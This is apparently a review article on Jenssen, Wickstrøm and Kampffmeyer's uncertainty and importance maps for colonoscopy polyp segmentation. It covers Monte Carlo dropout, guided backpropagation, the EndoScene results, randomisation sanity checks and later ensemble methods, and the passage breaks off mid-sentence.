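# Robert Jenssen's work on uncertainty and interpretability in medical image segmentation

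## The clinical task and how the method works

Colorectal polyps are small abnormal growths in the colon. Some develop into colorectal cancer, one of the leading causes of cancer death worldwide. The usual way to find them in time is colonoscopy, in which a physician guides a thin tube with a camera through the colon and inspects its wall on a screen. The inspection typically takes between 20 minutes and an hour. *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen, 2019) cites a five-year survival rate of about 90% for patients diagnosed early and 14% for those diagnosed at an advanced stage.

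However, colonoscopy misses an estimated 8–37% of polyps, depending on their size and type, according to a 2006 review by Van Rijn and colleagues. The review covered tandem colonoscopies, in which the same patient has two examinations in a row and the second shows what the first overlooked. Tired or inexperienced physicians miss more. Software does not tire, so it could help physicians look for polyps during the examination or check the images afterwards. Checking images afterwards matters most for capsule endoscopy, where the patient swallows a small camera that returns 30,000 to 60,000 images. Such a program is a decision support system, which advises a physician who still makes the decision.

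Such a program can flag that an image contains a polyp somewhere, or it can label every pixel as polyp or background, which is called segmentation. Segmentation is harder, but it gives the physician the polyp's outline. The outline alone does not show how far to trust it. The method that Jenssen and his co-authors developed adds a map of the network's uncertainty, a map of the pixels that influenced the result, and an estimate of how stable that influence is.

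### Jenssen and the papers

Robert Jenssen is a professor in the machine learning group at UiT The Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø and director of Visual Intelligence, according to his university staff page, *Robert Jenssen*. Visual Intelligence is a research centre for image analysis with eight years of funding from the Research Council of Norway and a group of private and public partners. His research topics include information theoretic learning, kernel methods and explainable AI.

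The polyp work began as Wickstrøm's master's thesis, *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation* (2018), which Jenssen supervised and Michael Kampffmeyer co-supervised. Later that year, the three published a short workshop paper under the same title (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen, 2018), which compared two networks and showed uncertainty and importance maps for both. The journal article appeared online in November 2019 and in the 2020 volume of *Medical Image Analysis*. It added a third network, a second set of test images and their own method, Monte Carlo guided backpropagation, which Wickstrøm had already proposed in his master's thesis as "Monte Carlo Gradients". He included the article in his 2022 doctoral thesis.

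### From image to outline

All the networks in these papers are fully convolutional networks, which take an image and return a class probability for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small filters, mostly 3×3 pixels, across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then sets negative responses to zero. The first half of the network, the encoder, alternates these layers with pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block, halving the height and width. Five rounds of pooling shrink a 224×224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid. Each cell summarises a large part of the image but no longer holds the exact position of an edge. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid back to the original size.

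At the end each pixel has two scores, one for polyp and one for background. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_{\text{polyp}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{polyp}}}}{e^{z_{\text{polyp}}} + e^{z_{\text{background}}}}$$

For example, scores of 2 for polyp and 0 for background give a polyp probability of 0.88. The pixel gets the label of the more likely class, and the pixels labeled "polyp" form the outline.

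To grade an outline, the authors compare it with one that physicians drew. Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the pixels that the two outlines share divided by the pixels that either covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{prediction} \cap \text{expert}|}{|\text{prediction} \cup \text{expert}|}$$

Suppose the network and the physician each mark 1,000 pixels and agree on 700 of them. Together they cover 1,300, so the IoU is 700/1,300, or 0.54. This is stricter than the 70% overlap, and plain accuracy would be far too lenient. If a polyp fills 5% of an image, a network that finds nothing still labels 95% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU for the polyp class is zero. For this reason, Jenssen and his colleagues used the polyp IoU on a separate validation set to decide when to stop training.

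### The three networks and their dropout layers

The authors chose three well-known designs so that the novelty would be in the maps rather than the architecture. The networks differ in how the decoder recovers lost detail and in where they use dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, normally only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. In all three networks, each unit in a dropout layer has a 50% chance of being switched off.

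| Network | Parameters | How the decoder recovers detail | Where dropout sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8 | 134.5 million | Learned enlargement, plus feature maps from two earlier encoder stages | Two convolutional layers at the lowest resolution, at the start of the decoder |
| U-Net | 27.5 million | Learned enlargement, with the encoder's feature maps of matching size attached at every step | Both convolutional layers of the last encoder block |
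| SegNet | 29.5 million | Returns each value to the position that pooling took it from | The last three encoder blocks and the first three decoder blocks |

FCN-8 is named for its last step, an eightfold enlargement. Its encoder copies the image classifier VGG-16 and starts from weights VGG-16 learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. U-Net's designers built it for biomedical images. SegNet came out of work on scene understanding. Jenssen and his co-authors started from its standard version, which had no dropout. They added dropout, following earlier work by Kendall and colleagues, partly to prevent overfitting and partly because their uncertainty estimate needs it. In Wickstrøm's layer-by-layer listing, dropout applies to 18 of SegNet's convolutional layers, compared with two each in FCN-8 and U-Net.

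This difference affects how to read the maps, because the uncertainty estimate comes from the randomness of dropout. FCN-8 and U-Net apply dropout at only two layers, deep in the network, so everything before those layers produces the same output every time. If SegNet's map shows more uncertainty than FCN-8's for the same image, SegNet may be less reliable on that image, or it may just have more dropout layers, and the maps alone are not enough to tell which.

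### Monte Carlo dropout

A network's softmax output is an unreliable measure of its confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a network can return a probability close to 1 for an input far from anything in its training data. Wickstrøm gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. If the input is a picture of a car, the classifier must still divide its probability between cat and dog, and it may well put nearly all of it on one of them.

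The trouble is that an ordinary network has a single set of weights, though many other sets would have fitted the training data about as well. On familiar images those alternatives would mostly agree. On strange ones they might not, and a single network gives no hint of that. The Bayesian remedy is to average over all possible weights, each in proportion to how plausible the data make it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW$$

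Here *x* is the new image, *y* its labelling, *D* the training data and *W* the weights. The first factor under the integral is the softmax output of a network with weights *W*, which one forward pass computes. The second factor, the posterior, is the plausibility of those weights given the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of this size, and the integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, more than 130 million for FCN-8.

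Gal and Ghahramani's way round this is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, *q*(*W*), from which sampling is trivial. Take the trained weights and multiply them by random zeros and ones:

$$W_i = M_i \cdot \text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

*M*ᵢ is the weight matrix of layer *i*, and each *z* is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. A zero removes one unit's contribution to the next layer, as dropout does. Their paper proves that training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) amounts to bringing *q* as close as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the posterior of a probabilistic model called the deep Gaussian process. A network already trained with dropout therefore provides a usable *q* without retraining.

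The polyp networks fit this theory only loosely. The proof assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but these networks have it in only some layers. The calculation treats the weights in a layer without dropout as certain, so the uncertainty map does not reflect uncertainty about the early filters. The workshop networks also had no weight decay, which is another departure from the theory. The procedure can still produce useful numbers, but the theorem does not guarantee this, so it has to be shown by experiment.

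With *q* in place, random sampling can stand in for the integral. Leave dropout on at prediction time and run the same image through the network *T* times. Each pass silences a different random set of units and gives a slightly different polyp probability *p*ₜ for every pixel. The average of these probabilities is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_t - \bar{p}\right)^2}$$

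This is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the image that shows *s* for every pixel is the uncertainty map. Wickstrøm and colleagues used only ten passes. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten draws has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so small differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels mean little. In the thesis, Wickstrøm left the number of passes and the best dropout rate as open questions. He noted that too low a rate might vary the network too little and understate the uncertainty.

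An invented example with five passes shows what the standard deviation picks up and what it leaves out.

| Pixel | Polyp probability in five passes | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Pixel A is clearly part of a polyp, and all five passes give it similar values. The output for pixel B depends heavily on which units are off, so it appears bright on the map. Every pass gives pixel C a 50% chance of being polyp, so the map shows no uncertainty there, even though the prediction is as uncertain as it can be. The standard deviation measures only how much the passes differ, so it misses ambiguity in the image itself, such as a blurred rim where even a perfect model could do no better than even odds.

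A standard identity makes the gap exact. If the label is a yes-or-no matter with average probability *p̄*, its total variance splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t) + s^2$$

The sum on the right is the indecision within each pass, and *s*² is the disagreement between passes. Pixels B and C both have a total of 0.25. For B, 0.18 of that is indecision and 0.07 is disagreement, while for C all of it is indecision. B is therefore among the brightest pixels on the map and C is black, although the two are equally doubtful overall. Gal and Ghahramani's variance formula for regression includes a noise term as well as the spread between passes, but the polyp maps show only the spread. A display of the average probability would show the doubt about pixel C, but a physician with only the black-and-white outline and the uncertainty map would not see it.

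### Guided backpropagation

The importance map answers a different question: which pixels of the input made the network predict a polyp? The starting point is the gradient. For a small change to the image *x*, the polyp score *S* behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels,

$$S(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

and the size of each entry in *w* tells how strongly the score reacts to that pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes these entries by working backwards from the score to the image, one layer at a time. Wickstrøm describes two practical choices. He takes the gradient of the score before the softmax, which would distort the relative sizes, and he keeps only the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, so that the result is a single-channel image.

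Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed a cleaner variant, almost as a by-product of a paper about whether image classifiers need pooling layers. Their change concerns only what happens at a ReLU on the way back. Write *a* for the value that entered the unit on the forward pass and *g* for the gradient that arrives from the layer above. Guided backpropagation then passes down

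$$g' = g \cdot [a > 0] \cdot [g > 0]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as a combination of two older rules. Ordinary backpropagation checks only whether the unit was active on the forward pass. The deconvolution method, an earlier visualisation technique, checks only whether the returning gradient is positive. Four units from a worked example in Wickstrøm's thesis cover all the cases:

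| Forward value *a* | Arriving gradient *g* | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the unit that passes both checks remains. Because this happens at every ReLU in the network, far fewer pixels are highlighted in the final image, which is sharper as a result. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) illustrates this with heat maps from another network.

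The rule that sharpens the map also discards negative gradients at every layer. These gradients mark features that count against a polyp, so the map can show only features that count in favour of one. The map is also no longer the true gradient of anything the network computes. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether it still reflects what the network has learned, because a map could look clean even if it didn't.

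### Monte Carlo guided backpropagation

A single importance map has the same weakness as a single prediction: it comes from one set of weights, and another equally good set might have highlighted other pixels. The authors' own method applies the dropout trick to the map as well. It switches off a random set of units, runs the image forward to get the polyp scores, and runs guided backpropagation back to the image with the same units still off. After *T* rounds, each input pixel *i* has *T* gradient values, and their standard deviation estimates how uncertain that pixel's importance is:

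$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(g_{t,i} - \bar{g}_i\right)^2}$$

Here *g*ₜ,ᵢ is the guided gradient at pixel *i* in round *t*, and *ḡ*ᵢ is its average over the rounds. The experiments again used ten rounds and a dropout rate of 0.5.

Equation 4 in the article differs slightly from this formula. It has the gradient with respect to θ, the network's weights. Taken literally, that would give one number per weight, which could not form an image. The surrounding text makes clear that the map uses the gradient at the input pixels. It describes the left side of the equation as the gradient of the input features and says the standard deviation is taken "over the gradients of each input pixel". Equation 4 also gives only the average over rounds, while the uncertainty is the spread around that average.

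The spread is hard to interpret without the average. Suppose a pixel on the polyp's edge has gradients of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 in five rounds. Its importance is high and steady, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A pixel on a fold of the colon has 0, 5, 0, 6 and 1. Its average of 2.4 is enough to show up on an ordinary importance map, but its standard deviation is 2.6, and it had no influence in two of the five rounds. A pixel in a dark corner has 0 every time, so its standard deviation is 0, lower than that of the polyp's edge, because it never matters. In the thesis, Wickstrøm displayed the standard deviation by itself, with bright green for high uncertainty, so the dark corner and the steady edge would both look dark. The article combines importance and certainty in one picture, where green instead marks pixels that are reliably important and red marks pixels that might be important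 but whose estimate is unstable.

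## What the polyp experiments found

### The images

Wickstrøm and colleagues trained and tested their networks on EndoScene, a public collection of 912 colonoscopy images from 36 patients, with physicians' outlines of the polyps. Vázquez, Bernal and colleagues combined two older collections to make it in *A Benchmark for Endoluminal Scene Segmentation of Colonoscopy Images* (2017). They assigned 547 images from 20 patients to training, 183 from 8 patients to validation and 182 from the other 8 to testing, so no patient appears in more than one set. The images are frames from 44 video sequences, and frames from one sequence can look nearly the same, so a random division would have raised the scores of networks that recognised polyps from their training images.

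The test set is small, though. Images of one patient resemble each other, so 182 images from eight patients carry much less information than 182 images from 182 patients. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of images, *m* the number per patient (about 23 here) and *ρ* the correlation between a network's scores on two images of the same patient. If *ρ* were 0.5, the 182 images would be worth about 15 independent ones. One or two unusual patients could change the ranking of the networks.

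Every EndoScene image also contains a polyp, so the scores don't measure how often a network would raise a false alarm in healthy stretches of colon, which make up most of a real examination.

A second set of images came from a 2015 polyp detection challenge at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. Bernal, Tajkbaksh and colleagues describe the challenge's still-image test set in *Comparative Validation of Polyp Detection Methods in Video Colonoscopy* as 196 high-definition images of 44 polyps from a hospital in Paris, including shots of polyps that are easy to confuse with folds or blood vessels. Two thirds of EndoScene comes from a hospital in Barcelona that used another make of endoscope, so the Paris images are a useful check on whether the maps look sensible elsewhere. Jenssen and his co-authors used the challenge images for example maps and a precision-recall plot, but reported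 segmentation scores only for EndoScene.

### Segmentation scores

The 2020 article lists these scores for the EndoScene test set:

| Method | Background IoU | Polyp IoU | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDEM | 0.799 | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.756 |
| FCN-8, Vázquez and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.509 | 0.727 | 0.949 |
| U-Net | 0.945 | 0.516 | 0.723 | 0.945 |
| SegNet | 0.933 | 0.522 | 0.727 | 0.935 |
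| FCN-8, Wickstrøm and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.587 | 0.767 | 0.949 |

SDEM, short for Segmentation from Energy Maps, is an older hand-designed method that uses peaks and valleys in the pixel values. All the neural networks score more than twice as high as SDEM on polyps.

The new FCN-8 is clearly the best, nearly eight points above the earlier FCN-8. In his thesis, Wickstrøm attributes the improvement to batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each layer to make training easier, and to the pretrained ImageNet weights. The earlier network had neither. Wickstrøm and his co-authors also rotated, zoomed and sheared their training images at random, while the earlier FCN-8's score of 0.509 comes from a version trained without those distortions. Distortions can have a large effect. When Vázquez and colleagues added them to a four-class version of their network, its polyp IoU rose from 0.385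 to 0.516. It is therefore unclear how much each of the three changes contributed to the eight points. SegNet also had batch normalisation, a pretrained encoder and distorted training images, but it reached only 0.522.

Pixel accuracy hides the improvement entirely, since both FCN-8 versions have 0.949. A little arithmetic shows how. Let *e* be the share of all pixels that a network gets wrong and *TP* the share that it correctly labels as polyp. The pixels that either outline covers are the correct polyp pixels plus all the errors, so

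$$\text{IoU}_{\text{polyp}} = \frac{TP}{TP + e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP = e \cdot \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{polyp}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{polyp}}}$$

Both networks have the same total error, *e* = 0.051. Assuming both teams pooled the test pixels the same way, the earlier network correctly labelled 5.3% of all pixels as polyp and the new one 7.2%. The new network therefore found over a third more polyp tissue, but it must also have labelled more background as polyp. Accuracy is unchanged because it weights both kinds of error equally. SegNet even has a lower accuracy than the earlier FCN-8 but a slightly higher polyp IoU.

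Polyp IoU can also mislead, because it pools pixels from all images and large polyps dominate it. If a network outlines a polyp of 20,000 pixels perfectly and misses another of 500 pixels, its IoU over the two images is still 0.98, though a physician would count one of the two polyps as missed. The table would have been more useful with a count of the polyps each network found.

Each network also has only one score, with no measure of how much it would vary over repeated training runs. U-Net and SegNet are 0.006 apart, and I wouldn't read anything into a gap that small. FCN-8's lead is more credible, partly because Wickstrøm chose each network by its validation score rather than its test score. His plots of the test scores during training show that other stopping points would have done better on the test set.

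### Slips in the printed table

A few of the printed numbers are wrong or inconsistent with each other. U-Net's two class scores average 0.731, not the printed 0.723. For SDEM, Wickstrøm and his co-authors reported a background IoU of 0.739 and a mean of 0.480 in the 2018 workshop paper, but the thesis and the 2020 article have 0.799 and 0.412.

In the original benchmark, Vázquez and colleagues list 73.93% for background, so 0.799 is probably a typing error. Their mean of 41.19% covers four classes, because they also scored the lumen (the hollow of the colon) and bright reflections. It doesn't belong in a column of two-class means, where the workshop paper's 0.480 is correct. The row also combines results from three hand-designed methods, and SDEM supplied only the polyp part. The workshop paper gives its own best mean IoU inconsistently, as 76.06% in the abstract and 0.767 in the table.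 None of these problems affects the polyp IoU column, on which the comparison is based.

### Where the networks were uncertain

The article's first example is a large, elliptical polyp that all three networks outline well. The uncertainty maps, each computed from ten passes, are dark except for a bright rim along the polyp's border. Uncertainty makes sense there, since even physicians can't say exactly where a polyp ends and the colon begins.

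In the second example, all three networks miss a small polyp. The maps show large uncertain regions, and the authors conclude that wrong predictions look distinctly different from correct ones. If that held generally, a physician could learn to distrust an outline when the map shows uncertainty over a wide area.

The uncertainty maps don't always match the networks' errors, even in the group's own examples. The thesis includes a small polyp that all three networks missed while labelling the same piece of normal colon as polyp. FCN-8 was uncertain about the whole false polyp, but SegNet and U-Net were uncertain only about its border, just as they were for polyps they had outlined correctly. All three maps did show some uncertainty where the real polyp was, so a careful reader might have looked there. In another image, SegNet outlined the polyp correctly, but its map also showed uncertainty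 in other parts of the colon.

Examples don't show how common each pattern is, but the article also has one analysis of the whole test set. The authors discarded every pixel whose uncertainty was above a threshold, computed precision and recall on the rest, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. Precision is the share of pixels labelled polyp that are polyp, and recall is the share of polyp pixels that the network labels as polyp. As the threshold rose and less certain pixels were included, precision fell. Recall for polyps rose slightly at low thresholds and then stayed flat.

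The fall in precision is encouraging because it means that false polyp pixels tend to be uncertain. The flat recall is less encouraging. If missed polyp pixels also tended to be uncertain, recall would be high among the certain pixels and drop as uncertain pixels were included. Suppose a network finds 600 of the 800 polyp pixels it is certain about and 150 of the 200 it is uncertain about. Recall is 0.75 with or without the uncertain pixels, and the network is certain about 200 of the 250 polyp pixels it misses. Such software was built to reduce missed polyps, but on this evidence the uncertainty map is better at exposing false alarms.

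The authors write that wrong predictions are "significantly" more uncertain, but they report no significance test in the main text or the appendices. The sample may be too small for a convincing one. Bernal and colleagues judged that the challenge had too few still images to test for differences between detection methods, and that set has more images than the EndoScene test set.

I think a bigger gap is that the experiment doesn't compare Monte Carlo dropout with any other measure of uncertainty. The obvious one is the ordinary softmax probability, which needs only one pass. Pixels with a probability near 0.5 are probably wrong more often than pixels near 0 or 1, so discarding them first would probably raise precision too. Another is the disagreement among several separately trained networks, known as a deep ensemble. Without either comparison, the experiment shows that Monte Carlo dropout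 carries some information about errors, but not that it is worth ten passes.

Comparisons between the networks' maps are weaker still. Wickstrøm noticed that FCN-8's maps showed less uncertainty than SegNet's and U-Net's on images with many folds, and suggested that the larger network had learned to distinguish the edges of folds from the edges of polyps. That may be so, but SegNet also has dropout in more of its blocks, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison with U-Net is somewhat fairer because U-Net and FCN-8 each have dropout in only one block, although in different parts of the network.

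### What the importance maps highlighted

For the large polyp that all three networks found, the importance maps highlight its edge, especially on the left and at the bottom. For the small polyp that all three missed, the maps differ in which pixels they mark as important. The authors conclude that the networks use the edges and shape of polyps to find them.

The workshop paper includes a more informative pair of maps, for an image in which both FCN-8 and SegNet detect the polyp but SegNet also labels part of a ridge in the colon as a second polyp. FCN-8's map highlights the real polyp, while SegNet's also highlights ridges. This suggests that SegNet made the mistake because it responds to edges and doesn't always distinguish polyp edges from other edges. The uncertainty map supports this explanation, since the false polyp lies on a long ridge of high uncertainty.

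"Edges" is a fair description of what these maps show, but "shape" is more of an inference, because a network could respond to short pieces of edge without detecting how they fit together. In another image, FCN-8's map covers the whole top edge of the polyp, while SegNet's covers only the left edge. The authors thought this might mean that FCN-8 has a deeper understanding of polyp shape, but added that such results are "still somewhat open to interpretation". Guided backpropagation might also highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

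### Three cases for Monte Carlo guided backpropagation

The authors tried their own method on FCN-8 alone. The main text shows three cases, with green for steady importance and red for unstable.

| Image | Segmentation | Ordinary importance map | With certainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICCAI | Polyp found | Highlights the polyp and a region at the far left | Polyp green, left region red |
| EndoScene | Polyp found | Highlights the polyp and a region towards the left | Polyp green, left region red |
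| MICCAI | Polyp missed, much of the colon labelled as polyp | Highlights large regions | No region reliably important |

In the first two cases, the method provides information missing from the ordinary map. A physician who saw only the ordinary map might wonder why a patch of normal colon at the left of the image had influenced the result. The coloured map shows that this patch's influence varies with the dropout pattern, while the polyp's influence is steady.

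The failed segmentation is the most interesting of the three. The ordinary importance map highlights large areas, just as it might for a large polyp, so it gives little hint that anything is wrong. The coloured map has no steady (green) region. If this were typical of failures, the absence of green would be a useful warning. But the uncertainty map for the same image also shows doubtful regions, so it isn't clear that a physician would need a second warning. The authors expect that practitioners "would be wary to trust" this prediction, but no practitioners took part in the experiments.

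Three selected images can't establish a rule, and the additional examples in the appendix are selected too. There is no count of how often correct outlines have a green region and how often wrong ones lack it. The 182 test images would have been enough for a first estimate, even with so few patients.

### Segmentation accuracy since then

Newer networks have surpassed these scores. Naseem, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *BAASNet*, tested a network with an extra branch for polyp edges on the standard split of EndoScene. Averaged over three training runs, it reached a mean IoU of 0.810 and a Dice score of 0.874. The Dice score is twice the number of pixels shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of the outlines' sizes. The 2020 FCN-8's score of 0.587 is equivalent to a Dice score of 0.74. Much of the improvement had come by 2022, when Yin and colleagues published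 a network that reached a mean IoU of 0.789, according to the comparison by Naseem and colleagues.

The two IoU figures may have been calculated differently. If all pixels were pooled, a Dice score of 0.874 would correspond to a polyp IoU of 0.777. The figure of 0.810 is higher, so Naseem and colleagues appear to have averaged over images, which gives small polyps as much weight as large ones. But averaging probably can't explain the gap of more than 0.2 between the two figures.

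Even a plain U-Net now does well with a pretrained encoder. In *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis*, Asare, Nguyen and Bagci (2025) report an IoU of 0.802 and a Dice score of 0.890 on Kvasir-SEG, a different collection of 1,000 images. These scores may be somewhat too high, because they used the same held-out images to choose the best version of each network and to score it. One of their tables gives a confidence interval of 0.958 to 0.965 for the Dice score, which can't be right for a mean of 0.890.

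BAASNet still does worse on images from collections it wasn't trained on. Naseem and colleagues trained it on another collection, PolypDB, and tested it on others without retraining. Its mean IoU was 0.797 on the Paris images from the MICCAI challenge but only 0.677 on CVC-ColonDB, one of the two collections that make up EndoScene. It also tends to miss parts of polyps when there is blood in the image or little contrast with the surrounding tissue.

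Segmentation networks have also become faster, which matters for a method that needs ten passes per image. Video at 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds for each image. Vázquez and colleagues measured 88 milliseconds for one pass of their FCN-8, so ten passes in a row would have taken almost a second. BAASNet needs about 16 to 22 milliseconds on a recent graphics card. Ten full passes at that speed would still be too slow for live video, but not every pass has to run the whole network. In FCN-8, dropout starts only after the encoder, so the encoder has to run only once per image.

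## Controlled tests of the maps and the group's later methods

### The randomisation test

The polyp networks' importance maps highlight edges, which might reflect what the networks learned or might come from guided backpropagation itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It compares an importance map from the trained network with one made after replacing the learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the two maps look the same, the first can't be showing what the trained network learned.

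They tried this on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, randomising its 17 blocks one after another, starting from the output. The plain gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. Their appendix reports a medical example in which the guided backpropagation maps of a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray were "virtually indistinguishable" with trained and random weights.

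A small calculation in the same paper shows where the edges could come from. Pass an image through a single 3×3 filter *w*, apply a ReLU and add up the results to get a score *S*. The gradient at pixel *u* is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} a_v\, w_{v-u}$$

where *N*(*u*) is the 3×3 block of positions centred on *u*, the offset between *v* and *u* picks out one of the nine filter weights, and *a* is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. On a smooth patch of colon wall, the nine neighbouring units are usually all active or all inactive. The gradient is either the sum of the nine weights or zero, and the patch looks flat on the map. Across an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient takes other values and the edge stands out. This happens for almost any *w*, including a random one. The calculation covers only one layer, and Adebayo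 and colleagues merely suggest that deeper networks behave similarly, but the hand X-ray fits.

### What this means for the polyp maps

If FCN-8's map traces the rim of a polyp, that is weak evidence for the authors' conclusion that the networks use polyp edges. A network that relies on the rim should produce such a map, but a network with random weights might well produce one too, because the rim is an edge in the image. The differences between FCN-8's and SegNet's maps don't settle the matter either, since two untrained networks with different designs could also produce different maps.

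Monte Carlo guided backpropagation may even make the problem harder to see. In FCN-8, dropout starts only after the encoder, so the same encoder units are active in all ten rounds. Dropout changes how strongly each coarse region counts, but much of the fine edge pattern comes from encoder layers that dropout doesn't affect. An edge could be steady, and therefore green on the coloured map, just because it comes from those layers.

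A direct test would be to compute the coloured maps for all 182 EndoScene test images, randomise FCN-8's weights from the output layer down, and compute the maps again with the same dropout patterns. Both sets of maps would have to explain the scores of the same output pixels, because a random network outlines different regions, and explaining different pixels would itself change the maps. An ordinary edge detector would serve as a baseline. If the polyp stayed green with random weights, the colour would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

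If the green disappeared, the method would have met a minimum requirement. One could test whether green pixels matter more than red ones by blurring a green region and a red region of equal size and comparing how much the predicted outline changes. The 2020 article includes neither experiment.

### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test's result depends on the images. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the middle. A trained network should highlight that object, and a random one may too, because there is little else to respond to. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the method.

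They built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after training. The evidence consists of example maps, but these show that guided backpropagation can reflect learning.

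Colonoscopy images are closer to these paired photographs than to a typical ImageNet picture. Folds, blood vessels and reflections all have edges, so the polyp is rarely the only thing a map could highlight. The randomisation test should therefore be more informative for polyp networks, and guided backpropagation might pass it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) raises two other objections. Uninformative maps can score well, presumably because noise differs every time. When only the upper layers are random, channels with large activations probably still contribute strongly, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Both are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but the second doesn't explain the hand X-ray, where all the weights were random.

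The outcome also varies from network to network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to networks that draw boxes around objects, using a smoothed form of guided backpropagation, and identifies one of them, Faster R-CNN, as failing. FCN-8, U-Net and SegNet would each need a separate test.

Randomising a network in many steps also takes a lot of computing. Hedström and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in 2024, which Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, describe and use. It compares only the trained network with a fully random one and measures the relative rise in entropy *H*, or disorder, of the map:

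$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

A positive score means that the random network's map is more disordered, which is the desired result. However, the score does not measure whether the map changed, which was the original question. If the highlighted area moved from the polyp to the opposite corner and kept its shape, the score would be about zero even though the map had changed completely.

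### Deep ensembles and data with known answers

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of a real image a network uses, so an importance map can't be checked against a known answer. For their next study, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series* (Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues, 2020), Jenssen and his co-authors generated data for which the answer was known. Each example was a noisy wave of 250 time steps with a spike that pointed either up or down, and the network had to tell which. The five steps of the spike and the two on either side counted as relevant, nine in all.

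They also changed both parts of the method. A deep ensemble of ten networks replaced dropout, and class activation mapping replaced guided backpropagation. Class activation mapping takes the outputs *z* of the last convolutional layer at time *t* and weights each by its contribution *w* to the class score:

$$r_t = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,t}\right)$$

Before the step that removes negative values, these relevance scores add up to the class score, so they break down a value the network computes. The values from guided backpropagation are not guaranteed to do so. Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation mapping, passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

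On average, 6.3 of the nine time steps that single networks rated most relevant were truly relevant (a share of 0.703), compared with 6.6 for ensembles (0.736) and 0.3 for random guessing. Class activation mapping clearly works on these data. The ensembles' advantage is statistically significant but small, about one extra relevant time step for every three series, and they take ten times as much training.

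The gain in consistency is larger. On recordings of single heartbeats, the authors retrained their models from new random weights and measured how well the five most relevant points agreed between runs. Agreement was 0.57 for single networks and 0.82 for ensembles. Some of the gain is automatic, because an average of ten maps varies less than a single map, whatever the maps show. Agreement also doesn't show that the maps are correct, since an edge detector would produce the same map every time.

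The 0.57 may be the more important number for the polyp work. Networks with the same design and training data disagreed on about two of their five most relevant points. Monte Carlo dropout varies a single trained network, so it may miss much of this disagreement, and a pixel could look reliably important in one FCN-8 but not in another.

The ensemble study also introduced a filter for uncertain relevance. It keeps the average relevance *μ*ₜ of a time step only if the networks' standard deviation *σ*ₜ there is below the average for the whole series:

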